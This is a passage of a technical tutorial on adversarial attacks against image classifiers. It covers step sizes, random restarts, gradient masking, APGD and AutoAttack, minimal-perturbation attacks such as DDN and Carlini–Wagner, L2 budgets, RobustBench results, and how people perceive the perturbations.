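The values for noisy starts assume noise of full length. Foolbox's BIM reaches the edge after five steps and has five more to move along it. Its PGD computes five times as many gradients but still misses 15% of the useful change. The last row shows an easy mistake in torchattacks, where the step size is an absolute number. If someone raises the budget to 3 without changing $\alpha$, the step lengths add up to only two thirds of the budget, so even an attack that starts from the photograph itself would not reach the edge.

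On a linear model, then, a random start only weakens the attack. It can help when the loss is not linear, because the gradient changes direction from point to point and different starts can lead to different images. Some of these may have a higher loss than the image the attack reaches from the photograph.

### Where different starts lead

An attack that starts from the photograph itself gives the same image every time, so repeating it adds nothing. With random starts, an evaluator can run the attack many times on each photograph and count the network as correct only if it withstands every run. Each of these runs is called a restart. Adding restarts can lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, and ten restarts take ten times as much computation as one.

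Mądry and colleagues used restarts to study how the loss varies within an L∞ budget. For pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they first followed 20 runs from different random starts. The loss rose in much the same way in each run and soon levelled off. They then ran the attack from 100,000 starts for each of five pictures per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both standard and adversarially trained networks, but were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

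The runs ended in different places, however. The final images were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss had a great many separate maxima of almost equal height, whereas on a linear model every sufficiently long run would end in the same corner of the box. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

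If all these maxima are about equally good, one run is nearly as useful as a thousand. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, so testing a network against PGD would be a fair test of its resistance to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where their restarts had not landed. The conjecture fits the networks they studied but fails badly for some others.

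### Starts that differ in the output

Since noise barely changes the class scores, a set of random starts may be less varied than it looks. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The starts were spread widely in the space of pictures, but the network gave them almost the same scores, with an average distance of 0.38 between the score lists of two starts.

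Their remedy is to choose a random direction in the space of scores and to move the picture that way before the attack begins. They draw a vector $w$ with one entry per class, each between −1 and 1, and take a few gradient steps that increase $w^\top S(x)$, where $S(x)$ is the list of scores. For an L2 attack, one step is

$$x \;\leftarrow\; \text{Project}_{x_0,\varepsilon}\left\{x + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x\big(w^\top S(x)\big)}{\|\nabla_x\big(w^\top S(x)\big)\|_2}\right\}$$

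with $x_0$ as the original photograph. This is the ordinary update with a random mixture of scores in place of the loss. Two such steps raised the average distance between starts from 0.38 to 6.41. Two ordinary PGD steps raised it only to 0.43, because they push all starts towards the same few wrong classes.

Tashiro and colleagues then compared attacks with 20 restarts and equal computation, subtracting the two extra steps from the attack's own step count. Under L∞ budgets, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 46.06% with ordinary noise to 44.45% with the new starts. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.3% on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. For L2 they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. With ten restarts, the new starts reduced the average change it needed from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and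 from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet.

These gains are modest but take little computation. On the same CIFAR-10 network, 180 restarts of a carefully tuned PGD with 1,000 steps each had brought accuracy down to 44.51%. The new starts did slightly better with 20 restarts of 20 steps, which is 400 gradients per picture instead of 180,000. The clustering that Mądry and colleagues observed was real, but these results show that some pictures also had adversarial versions within the budget that ordinary random starts were very slow to find.

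### When a network hides its gradient

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. True robustness can be much lower than this limit when there is gradient masking, which means that adversarial images exist within the budget but following the gradient does not lead to them.

A small invented example shows how the step size comes into it. Let $t$ be the distance from the photograph along one line, let the budget be 0.6, and let the loss be

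$$L(t) = t + 0.05 \sin 40t$$

The loss rises steadily on average, with a small ripple on top. With steps of 0.02, the attack climbs to 0.04 and then to 0.06, where the slope is negative, so it steps back to 0.04. It alternates between these two points forever, with a loss below 0.1. With steps of 0.15, it passes over the ripples and reaches the edge of the budget in four steps, where the loss is 0.55. If the network fails once the loss exceeds 0.3, the attack with short steps will never find the failure, and the network will seem robust.

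Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this kind of surface in practice when they examined a family of defences that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) had proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logits are the class scores before the softmax, and logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to pairs of pictures. Each pair is either a picture and its adversarial version or two clean pictures. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large scores. Kannan and colleagues had reported that pairing on clean pictures alone could compete with adversarial training on two datasets, with much less computation because it needs no attack during training.

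Mosbach and colleagues trained such networks themselves and attacked them with PGD under an L∞ budget of 76.5 brightness levels, which is 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Their MNIST results, as accuracy under attack, were:

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 levels, one start | 200 steps of 50 levels, one start | 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
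| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The settings in the first results column were the usual defaults for MNIST. They are weak even without gradient masking, because a pixel value that starts at one end of its allowed range needs 60 steps of 2.55 levels to reach the other end, and the attack takes 40. But the adversarially trained network lost only 2.5 points of accuracy when the attack took longer steps and more of them, while the other two lost more than 30. Restarts then removed nearly all the accuracy that remained.

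Plots of the loss for individual pictures show why. On the network with clean logit pairing, some pictures gave a high loss from almost any start, but others did so from only a few of the 10,000 starts, so a single-start result for these depends largely on luck. The restarts also lowered the adversarially trained network's score by 4.7 points, so a single run somewhat overstated its robustness too.

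On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels, the same treatment lowered the logit-squeezing network's accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 1.7%. It lowered the accuracy of a network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%. Pairing pictures with their adversarial versions seemed to give some protection of its own on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

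Ten thousand restarts of 200 steps take two million gradients per picture, too many for a routine test. Long steps need far fewer, and they already exposed most of the problem on CIFAR-10, where a single run of 400 steps cut the accuracy of logit squeezing to 7.0%. An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients is not guaranteed to expose the problem. On MNIST, one such attack, SPSA, left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy, higher than under PGD with long steps.

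The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists several other causes of masking: operations that have no derivative or are numerically unstable, random changes to the input or the network, and very long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. The problem was once widespread. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference.

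### Large scores and a zero gradient

Sometimes the loss function causes masking, and changing the step size cannot fix it. As the previous section showed, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain of the correct class. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a defended CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 81.3% on clean pictures and 78.9% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The network's scores were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, made the same attack much more effective. PGD with a loss based on score differences reduced accuracy to about 40%.

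A difference of scores can itself be very large or very small, so Croce and Hein divide it by another difference. Their "difference of logits ratio" is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{S_y - \max_{k \ne y} S_k}{S_{(1)} - S_{(3)}}$$

where $S_{(1)}$ and $S_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Take a picture of a dog with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and ostrich. The DLR loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the scores are 2,000, 1,000 and 0. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.41 to a number too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The DLR loss becomes positive exactly when the network makes a mistake.

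### A step size that adjusts itself

Long steps cross ripples and quickly replace starting noise with useful change, but they also overshoot, as in the two-pixel example. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss soon levelled off at nearly every fixed step size they tried. Extra steps then achieved little, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. With extremely short steps, the loss took longer to level off, but the results were no better.

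Their alternative, Auto-PGD or APGD, begins with very long steps and shortens them as it goes. The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole ball. In the right-angle example, steps of this length give a useful part of 0.89 after one step and 0.99 after two, so starting noise costs almost nothing. The L2 version first computes the ordinary update, $z_{k+1}$, and then mixes in a quarter of the previous movement:

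$$x_{k+1} = \text{Project}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big\}$$

The carried-over movement, or momentum, keeps the early long steps from swinging about too wildly.

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which suggests that the steps are too long. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since, because the attack may be going round in a circle. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

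The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and the intervals then shrink by 3 percentage points each time, to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the step size is halved at every checkpoint, it is $\varepsilon/64$ after step 93. A longer run has more steps for exploration before refinement begins. The user sets only the number of steps and gets the best image found during the run.

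Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 of 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The best fixed step size varied so much between networks that nobody could have known it in advance. One network had an accuracy of 67% under plain PGD with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and 57% with steps of $2\varepsilon$, while another had 6% with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ and 17% with steps of $2\varepsilon$. Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking in the networks where $2\varepsilon$ worked best, since PGD with such long steps resembles a random search with some guidance.

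The choice of PGD version matters much less for L2 budgets. The tests covered five CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.5 and an ImageNet network with a budget of 3, all trained for L2 robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, the six versions of PGD differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on any CIFAR-10 network and by 0.4 on the ImageNet network. APGD was usually the best or close to it, with margins of a few hundredths of a point. Almost any sensible step size works for 100-step runs on networks like these.

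This does not extend to short runs, where the arithmetic of the right-angle example still applies and a small $\alpha$ can leave the attack unfinished. Even with a step size of $\varepsilon/10$, a run of 100 steps has a total length of ten budgets, which is five times the default for Foolbox's BIM and eight times the default for its PGD.

### Several attacks at once

Since any single attack may fail on some network, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a targeted DLR loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient. A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

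AutoAttack was run on 49 networks without random components, taken from recently published defences. It found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of them, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. The differences were smaller for the six networks tested with an L2 budget, at 0.1 to 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 points on ImageNet.

Two of the L∞ networks show why using a variety of attacks helps. One had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the targeted DLR loss. The other used a discontinuous activation function, which makes gradients nearly useless. FAB failed on every picture that this network classified correctly, and the two versions of APGD reduced its accuracy to 40% and 32%. Square Attack reduced it to 20%, and later, with more attempts, to 8% on a sample of 500 pictures.

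### How plain L2 attacks rank

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions. Each attack was allowed 2,000 passes through the network per picture, counting forward and backward passes separately, and the benchmark recorded the smallest change that succeeded. BIM and PGD need a fixed budget, so the benchmark ran them about ten times per picture, with roughly 100 steps each, and raised or lowered the budget after each run. It always kept the best adversarial image found during the search, even if the attack later moved away from it.

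The score, called optimality, compares an attack's result on each picture with the best result from any tested attack. An attack that always matches the best result gets 100%, and one that never succeeds within the relevant range of budgets gets 0%. The L2 tests on CIFAR-10 covered five networks. The last column below gives the average score over all five, and the two columns before it give the scores on a standard network and on one with strong adversarial training.

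| Attack and library | Standard network | Robust network | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD, original code | 97.9 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 97.4 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
| PGD, torchattacks | 93.9 | 94.9 | 83.0 |
| PGD, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 96.1 | 93.3 | 82.4 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 93.6 | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| PGD, Adversarial Library | 78.5 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
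| Single gradient step, Foolbox | 45.5 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| BIM, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 34.2 | 23.8 | 22.6 |

DDN takes the same normalised gradient steps as L2 BIM but adjusts its budget after every step, lowering it when the image fools the network and raising it when it does not. It shared first place with APGD, and none of the attacks in first place used a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the leading attacks set the step length independently of the gradient's length, as L2 BIM does.

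Foolbox's plain BIM still came close to the leading attacks on the standard network and the robust one. Most of its shortfall came from two unusual networks, one trained so that its robustness can be proved (a certified defence) and one that masks its gradients. On ImageNet it ranked third among L2 attacks, ahead of APGD. Plain BIM with about 100 steps is therefore nearly as good as the leading attacks for making adversarial images on an ordinary classifier.

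BIM also beat Foolbox's PGD on all five CIFAR-10 networks. The two differ in default step size as well as in PGD's random start, and the benchmark does not separate these effects. If the benchmark kept the default step sizes, PGD's 100 steps of $\varepsilon/40$ would have recovered about 99% of the budget on a linear model. The budget initially lost to the noise can therefore hardly explain gaps of 4 to 12 points, and PGD's shorter steps may matter more.

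Restarts can also weaken an attack when computation is limited. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs APGD with five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. In the L1 tests, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the Toolbox version scored 26% and the original 91%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the restarts, which used up the allowed computation before the search could try smaller budgets.

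## How the size of the budget changes the result

The step size and the number of steps determine how much of its budget an attack uses. The budget limits how far the image can differ from the original, and so affects how often the network fails, how confident its mistakes are and whether anyone can see the change. Common L2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

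### From a length to brightness levels

If an attack spreads its change evenly over $n$ pixel values, each value moves by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. If it changes only 1% of the values, each can move ten times as far for the same L2 length. In levels out of 255, this gives:

| Pictures | Pixel values | L2 budget | Change per value, spread evenly | Change per value, on 1% of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
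| MNIST | 784 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 137 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 23 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3 | 2.0 | 20 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 3 | 1.5 | 15 |

The square of the budget gives the number of values that could go all the way from black to white. A budget of 3 allows nine such changes, enough for three colour pixels. A budget of 0.5 is too small for even one, since no single value can change by more than half the range.

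The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels per value, which allows a change with an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget. But the L2 budget allows a single value to change by 127 levels, which the L∞ budget does not. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so accuracy under one budget cannot be converted into accuracy under the other.

Papers also measure pixels on different scales. A budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is 127.5 on the 0–255 scale, so the budgets of 20 to 80 that Metzen and colleagues used are smaller. Normalisation also changes the scale, though less obviously. Many networks subtract the average brightness from each value and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly 0.25 for ordinary photographs. This makes every change about four times as large, so an attack that stops at 0.5 after normalisation has changed the original pixels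 by only about 0.125.

Some papers report a relative length instead. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides the length of the change by the length of the picture. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 27.7, so a change of 0.5 would be reported as 0.018. The same change counts for more in a dark photograph than in a bright one, and the ratio is undefined for a black picture, whose length is zero.

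### Accuracy against budget

Accuracy under attack cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, measured how fast it falls. They ran three attacks on each test picture, each designed to find the smallest L2 change that causes a mistake, and kept the smallest change found. Accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of pictures that need a change larger than $\varepsilon$. One set of runs gives the accuracy at every budget, and the median size of the changes is the budget at which accuracy reaches 50%.

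Rony and colleagues compared a standard network with two robust ones. Mądry and colleagues had trained one against L∞ attacks. Rony's group trained the other on images from its own L2 attack, DDN, with perturbations limited to an L2 length of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on MNIST.

| Test | Standard network | Robust network, L∞ training | Robust network, DDN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
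| CIFAR-10, accuracy at ε = 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10, budget for 50% accuracy | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| MNIST, accuracy at ε = 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, accuracy at ε = 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| MNIST, budget for 50% accuracy | 1.39 | 1.83 | 2.55 |

An L2 budget of 0.125 halves the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, though the change would come to only about half a brightness level if spread evenly over the image. At the usual budget of 0.5, its accuracy is close to zero, so that budget is useful for comparing robust networks but not standard ones. An evaluator who made the normalisation mistake, testing 0.125 while believing it to be 0.5, would find the standard network right about half the time instead of almost never.

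Adversarial training helps a network withstand larger changes, but its accuracy still falls as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to make the two robust networks fail on half the pictures are about five and seven times as large in L2 norm as those needed for a network without this training. The network trained with DDN gets 89.0% of clean pictures right, but only 39.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest change it met in training.

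A larger budget also makes the network more confident in its mistakes. Suppose a network with two classes scores the correct one 6 points higher, and this lead shrinks linearly with distance, reaching zero at 0.12. An attack with that budget produces a tie. With a budget of 0.2, the wrong class leads by 4 points and has a probability of 98%. With a budget of 0.5, it leads by 19, and the correct class has a probability of less than one in a hundred million. Real scores do not stay linear over such distances, but this is roughly why an attack that uses its whole budget on a standard network tends to give the wrong class a probability near 100%.

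### RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep a public leaderboard that ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy at a single L2 budget, 0.5. They test each network with AutoAttack and welcome stronger attacks from outside, to show the lowest accuracy anyone has reached. They accept only networks with usable gradients, no random components and no optimisation loop inside, since defences that break these rules often just mask the gradient.

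The best network of 2019 in their table classifies 69.24% of pictures correctly under attack. The record rose to 80.53% in October 2020, 82.32% in March 2021 and 84.97% in February 2023. The 2023 network, a large WideResNet trained using a diffusion model (a type of image generator), is still first in the table, and it classifies 95.54% of clean pictures correctly. A network of similar design from June 2024, with an extra treatment after training called MeanSparse, is second with 84.33% under attack. The standard network in the table scores 94.78% on clean pictures and 0.00% under attack. The DDN-trained network scores 66.44% under attack, about a point below the figure its makers got with three attacks, so those attacks had come close to the later standard test.

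Progress on this list seems to have stopped, or at least moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 20 robust networks in the L2 ranking in July 2026, none published after 2024. Their average accuracy was 91.79% on clean pictures and 76.36% under attack. Bunzel gives the MeanSparse network 87.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. The leaderboard's figure may differ because it includes a stronger attack, while Bunzel's covers AutoAttack alone.

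Bunzel mainly studies how much robustness lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Compared with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture, networks trained for an L2 budget lose 3.5 percentage points on average, and those trained for an L∞ budget of 8 levels lose 7.6. Bunzel attributes the difference to the L2 budget being the weaker threat. One L2 network beat its reference by 0.4 points, but that reference had a similar architecture, not the same one. All nine networks compared with a reference of the same architecture lost accuracy, by 4.0 points on average.

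A ranking of two networks by accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ may not hold at $\varepsilon = 1$, because their accuracy curves can cross. Reporting a curve or the median smallest change avoids this problem but needs a different kind of attack.

### Searching for the smallest change

BIM looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. It is harder to search for the shortest change that causes a mistake, as Szegedy and colleagues did, because a simple projection can enforce a limit on length, but no such formula finds the nearest image that a deep network mislabels. Three well-known attacks deal with this problem in different ways.

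DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, pretends that the network is linear. For two classes with a score $f$ that changes sign at the boundary, it computes the gradient and jumps straight to where the boundary would be:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

If the picture has not changed class, the attack computes a new gradient at that point and moves the picture again. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the difference in scores by the length of the difference in gradients, then moves the picture towards the nearest one. At the end, it lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that the picture crosses the class boundary.

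On the two-pixel linear model from earlier, with the score $3a - 4b$ and the image (0.6, 0.2), DeepFool reaches the boundary in one jump, at (0.48, 0.36). This is the nearest boundary point, 0.2 away. On the model with the extra unit, the first jump ends at the same place, but the score there is still 0.24. The gradient is now $(3, 0)$, and a second jump reaches the boundary at (0.40, 0.36). The total change has a length of 0.256, although the nearest boundary point, (0.40, 0.30), is only 0.224 from the original image. DeepFool never undoes the part of its first jump that turned out to be unnecessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change.

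Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack of 2017 puts both goals into one formula. As Rony and colleagues describe it, the untargeted version searches for the picture $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2 + C\,\max\Big(S_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{k \ne y} S_k(\tilde{x}),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second favours changes that reduce the correct class's lead, until a rival class leads by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack looks for an image at the decision boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ produces more confident mistakes. The attack writes each pixel value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$ and searches over $u$, which keeps every value in the valid range without clipping.

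The constant $C$ is hard to choose. On a linear model whose boundary lies at a distance $d$ and whose score has a gradient of length $g$, the attack reaches the boundary only if $C$ is at least $2d/g$, which is 0.08 for the two-pixel linear model. If $C$ is far too large, the second term dominates the search, which then tends to settle on a longer change than necessary. The best value varies between pictures. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$. They also found that robust networks often need larger values, as expected from the formula, since their boundaries are further away and their gradients are usually smaller. The original attack therefore repeats the search with nine values of $C$, allowing up to 10,000 steps for each.

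DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", needs no such constant. It is L2 BIM with a budget that shrinks by 5% after each success and grows by 5% after each failure. It also rescales the change to exactly the current budget, lengthening it if necessary, whereas BIM only shortens it. Starting from a budget of 1, a hundred reductions of 5% bring it down to 0.006, or about one and a half brightness levels in a single value, so DDN can reach even the smallest possible change. Near the boundary, the budget alternately grows and shrinks. Each pair of steps multiplies it by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so it slowly shrinks while the gradient keeps improving the direction.

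Rony and colleagues compared the three attacks on standard networks, with 1,000 pictures from each dataset. The table gives the median L2 length, with the average number of gradients in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.41 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| DeepFool | 2.29 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.45 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
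| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.43 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 3% of the Carlini–Wagner median on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. DDN took about ten minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet pictures, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. This speed made it practical in 2018 to train networks on near-minimal L2 changes. In the AttackBench comparison described earlier, DDN was still among the best L2 attacks in 2024.

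DeepFool's results are erratic. Its median change on ImageNet is the smallest, but it failed on 1.5% of the pictures and its average change was slightly larger than DDN's. On MNIST it failed on a quarter of the pictures. In the CIFAR-10 tests behind the accuracy curves, DeepFool alone would have put the standard network's accuracy at 38.3% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, when the true figure is at most 0.1%. A search for the smallest change that takes little compute can thus overstate robustness as much as a badly tuned BIM.

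An attack that searches for the smallest change stops just across the boundary, where two classes are nearly tied, so a little noise can restore the correct label. BIM continues to the limit of its budget and usually produces a more confident mistake. The smallest-change attack is better for measuring how far an image is from the boundary, while BIM is better for producing a strong example of what the network takes for a given class.

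### Where the change goes

DDN's results also show how unevenly an L2 attack can use its budget. The attack rounded its pictures to whole brightness levels at every step, so every value it changed moved by at least 1/255. A change of length 0.319, the ImageNet median, can then affect at most about 6,600 of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 picture, which leaves at least 97% of them unchanged.

The norm determines how strongly a change concentrates on the pixels with the largest gradients. L2 and L∞ belong to a family of norms, written Lp:

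$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

L∞ is what remains as $p$ grows without limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give DeepFool's update for the general case, and its direction is the best linear step for any $p$ above 1. Each value changes in proportion to

$$|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

where $g_i$ is its entry in the gradient. Take two pixels, one with four times the gradient of the other. Under L∞ both change equally. Under L2 the first changes four times as much, at $p = 1.5$ sixteen times, and at $p = 1.3$ about a hundred times. Under L1 the whole change goes to the first pixel, as far as the valid range allows.

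In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four datasets. Because budgets in different norms can't be compared numerically, they set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. They measured how sparse each change was (how concentrated it was on a few pixels) and how smooth it was (how gradually it varied between neighbouring pixels).

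Smoothness increased with $p$ up to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity was highest at around 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. So an L2 change is about as smooth as one made with $p = 1.4$ but spreads over more of the picture. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity was at a $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5. It was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually somewhat higher for transformers.

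Surprisingly, sparsity did not peak at $p = 1$, the norm people usually choose to get sparse changes. This is partly because Duhme and colleagues used one attack for L1 and another for all higher values of $p$. When they ran the second attack at 1.01, it changed fewer pixels on most networks than the L1 attack did. After adversarial training, attacks with $p$ near 1 had to change a large share of the picture to succeed, and in some cases nearly all of it. The study did not include L∞, and it assumed that sparse, smooth changes are harder to see without testing this on human observers.

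### Does L2 length match what people see?

A change of a few brightness levels is easy to see in a clear sky and hard to see in foliage, but the L2 norm counts both the same. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, turned this into an attack. They start from the ordinary sign version of BIM and multiply the step at each pixel by a number between 0 and 1:

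$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i - \alpha\,E_i\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)_i$$

The map $E$ comes from the picture's local entropy. Around each pixel, the program counts how often each shade of grey occurs and computes

$$-\sum_p p \log p$$

where $p$ runs over the shares of the different shades. In a patch of uniform sky, one shade has a share of 1 and the entropy is zero. In leaves or gravel, many shades occur about equally often and the entropy is high. The attack changes only the busy regions.

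Thirty-five people saw 80 ImageNet pictures, each beside a copy for five seconds, and then decided whether the two were identical. The copy was either exact or altered by ordinary BIM or the entropy-based attack. Both attacks ran until the network classified the image as a chosen wrong class with 99% confidence. On average, people judged the BIM pairs identical less than half the time and the entropy-based pairs more than half the time, a very large difference for a study of this kind.

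In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, people called pairs of an original and an entropy-based image identical significantly less often than pairs of exact copies, so they did notice some of the changes. These results don't quite support the study's conclusion that people do not perceive the entropy-based images as different from the originals. The entropy-based images can show slight artefacts around sharp edges.

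A change with a larger L2 norm can be less visible than one with a smaller norm. Suppose the gradient is about equally strong all over a picture. If an attack is limited to a quarter of the pixels, the usable part of the gradient has only half the length, so the change needs twice the L2 norm to lower the score by the same amount. If that quarter is all foliage, people may still find the larger change harder to see. The size of $\varepsilon$ alone therefore doesn't prove whether a change is visible.

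People may also respond to changes that they would dismiss as noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made targeted adversarial images with a group of networks and showed them to people. Their main experiments used L∞ budgets of 2 to 16 brightness levels. An L2 budget of 3 on a 224 × 224 photograph allows about the same average change per value as the smallest of these budgets, although an L2 attack would distribute the change less evenly.

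In one experiment, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The attack had pushed one version towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", while the photograph showed neither. When asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the version pushed towards "cat" more often than chance. Another experiment compared an adversarial image with a version of the photograph that had the same change flipped left to right. Flipping the change keeps its size and general texture, but it no longer matches the picture. The bias was about 6 percentage points in both experiments, which had close to 400 participants each, and it grew with the budget.

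The perturbations changed the networks' answers but biased people's forced choices only slightly in the same direction, and nobody mistook the photograph for a picture of a cat. Still, the flipped control makes it hard to explain this bias as a general reaction to noise. The bias also tracked the outputs of a network that was not used to make the images.

Larger changes interfere with perception more crudely. With a budget of 32 levels and a very brief view, people made more mistakes on adversarial images than on flipped controls. Even with unlimited viewing time, their error rates on cats and dogs were 13.5% and 8.9%. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that changes this large may simply have covered parts of the picture that people needed.

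### When the correct label changes

The budget is meant to keep the changes too small to turn the picture into something else. If the budget is large enough, the changes can do this, and the network's new answer is then right.

If two pictures from different classes are a distance $D$ apart and the budget is larger than $D/2$, the picture halfway between them lies within the budget of both. Any label a network gives it is wrong for at least one of the two, so no network can resist every change within such a budget. A large enough budget can also erase the picture. For a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 around mid-grey, the distance to a plain grey rectangle is $0.25\sqrt{n}$, which is about 14 for CIFAR-10 and 97 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The usual budgets are around a thirtieth of these distances.

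A large enough budget can change what a picture shows long before it makes the picture unrecognisable, especially if the picture is simple. An MNIST digit is a thin white line on black, and an L2 budget of 2.4 allows nearly six pixels to change from black to white. That can be enough to close a gap or add a short stroke. In one of the adversarial images that Rony and colleagues made for their robust MNIST network, a 0 had changed so much that people would also read it as a 6. The adversarial digits shown for the standard network, which needed much smaller changes, still looked like their original class.

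Photographs can be altered more before they seem to show something else. On CIFAR-10, most adversarial images for the robust networks still resembled the originals, although one could pass for a cropped car, the class the network predicted. With robust networks and still larger budgets, such changes of content become common enough for researchers to use them as a tool.

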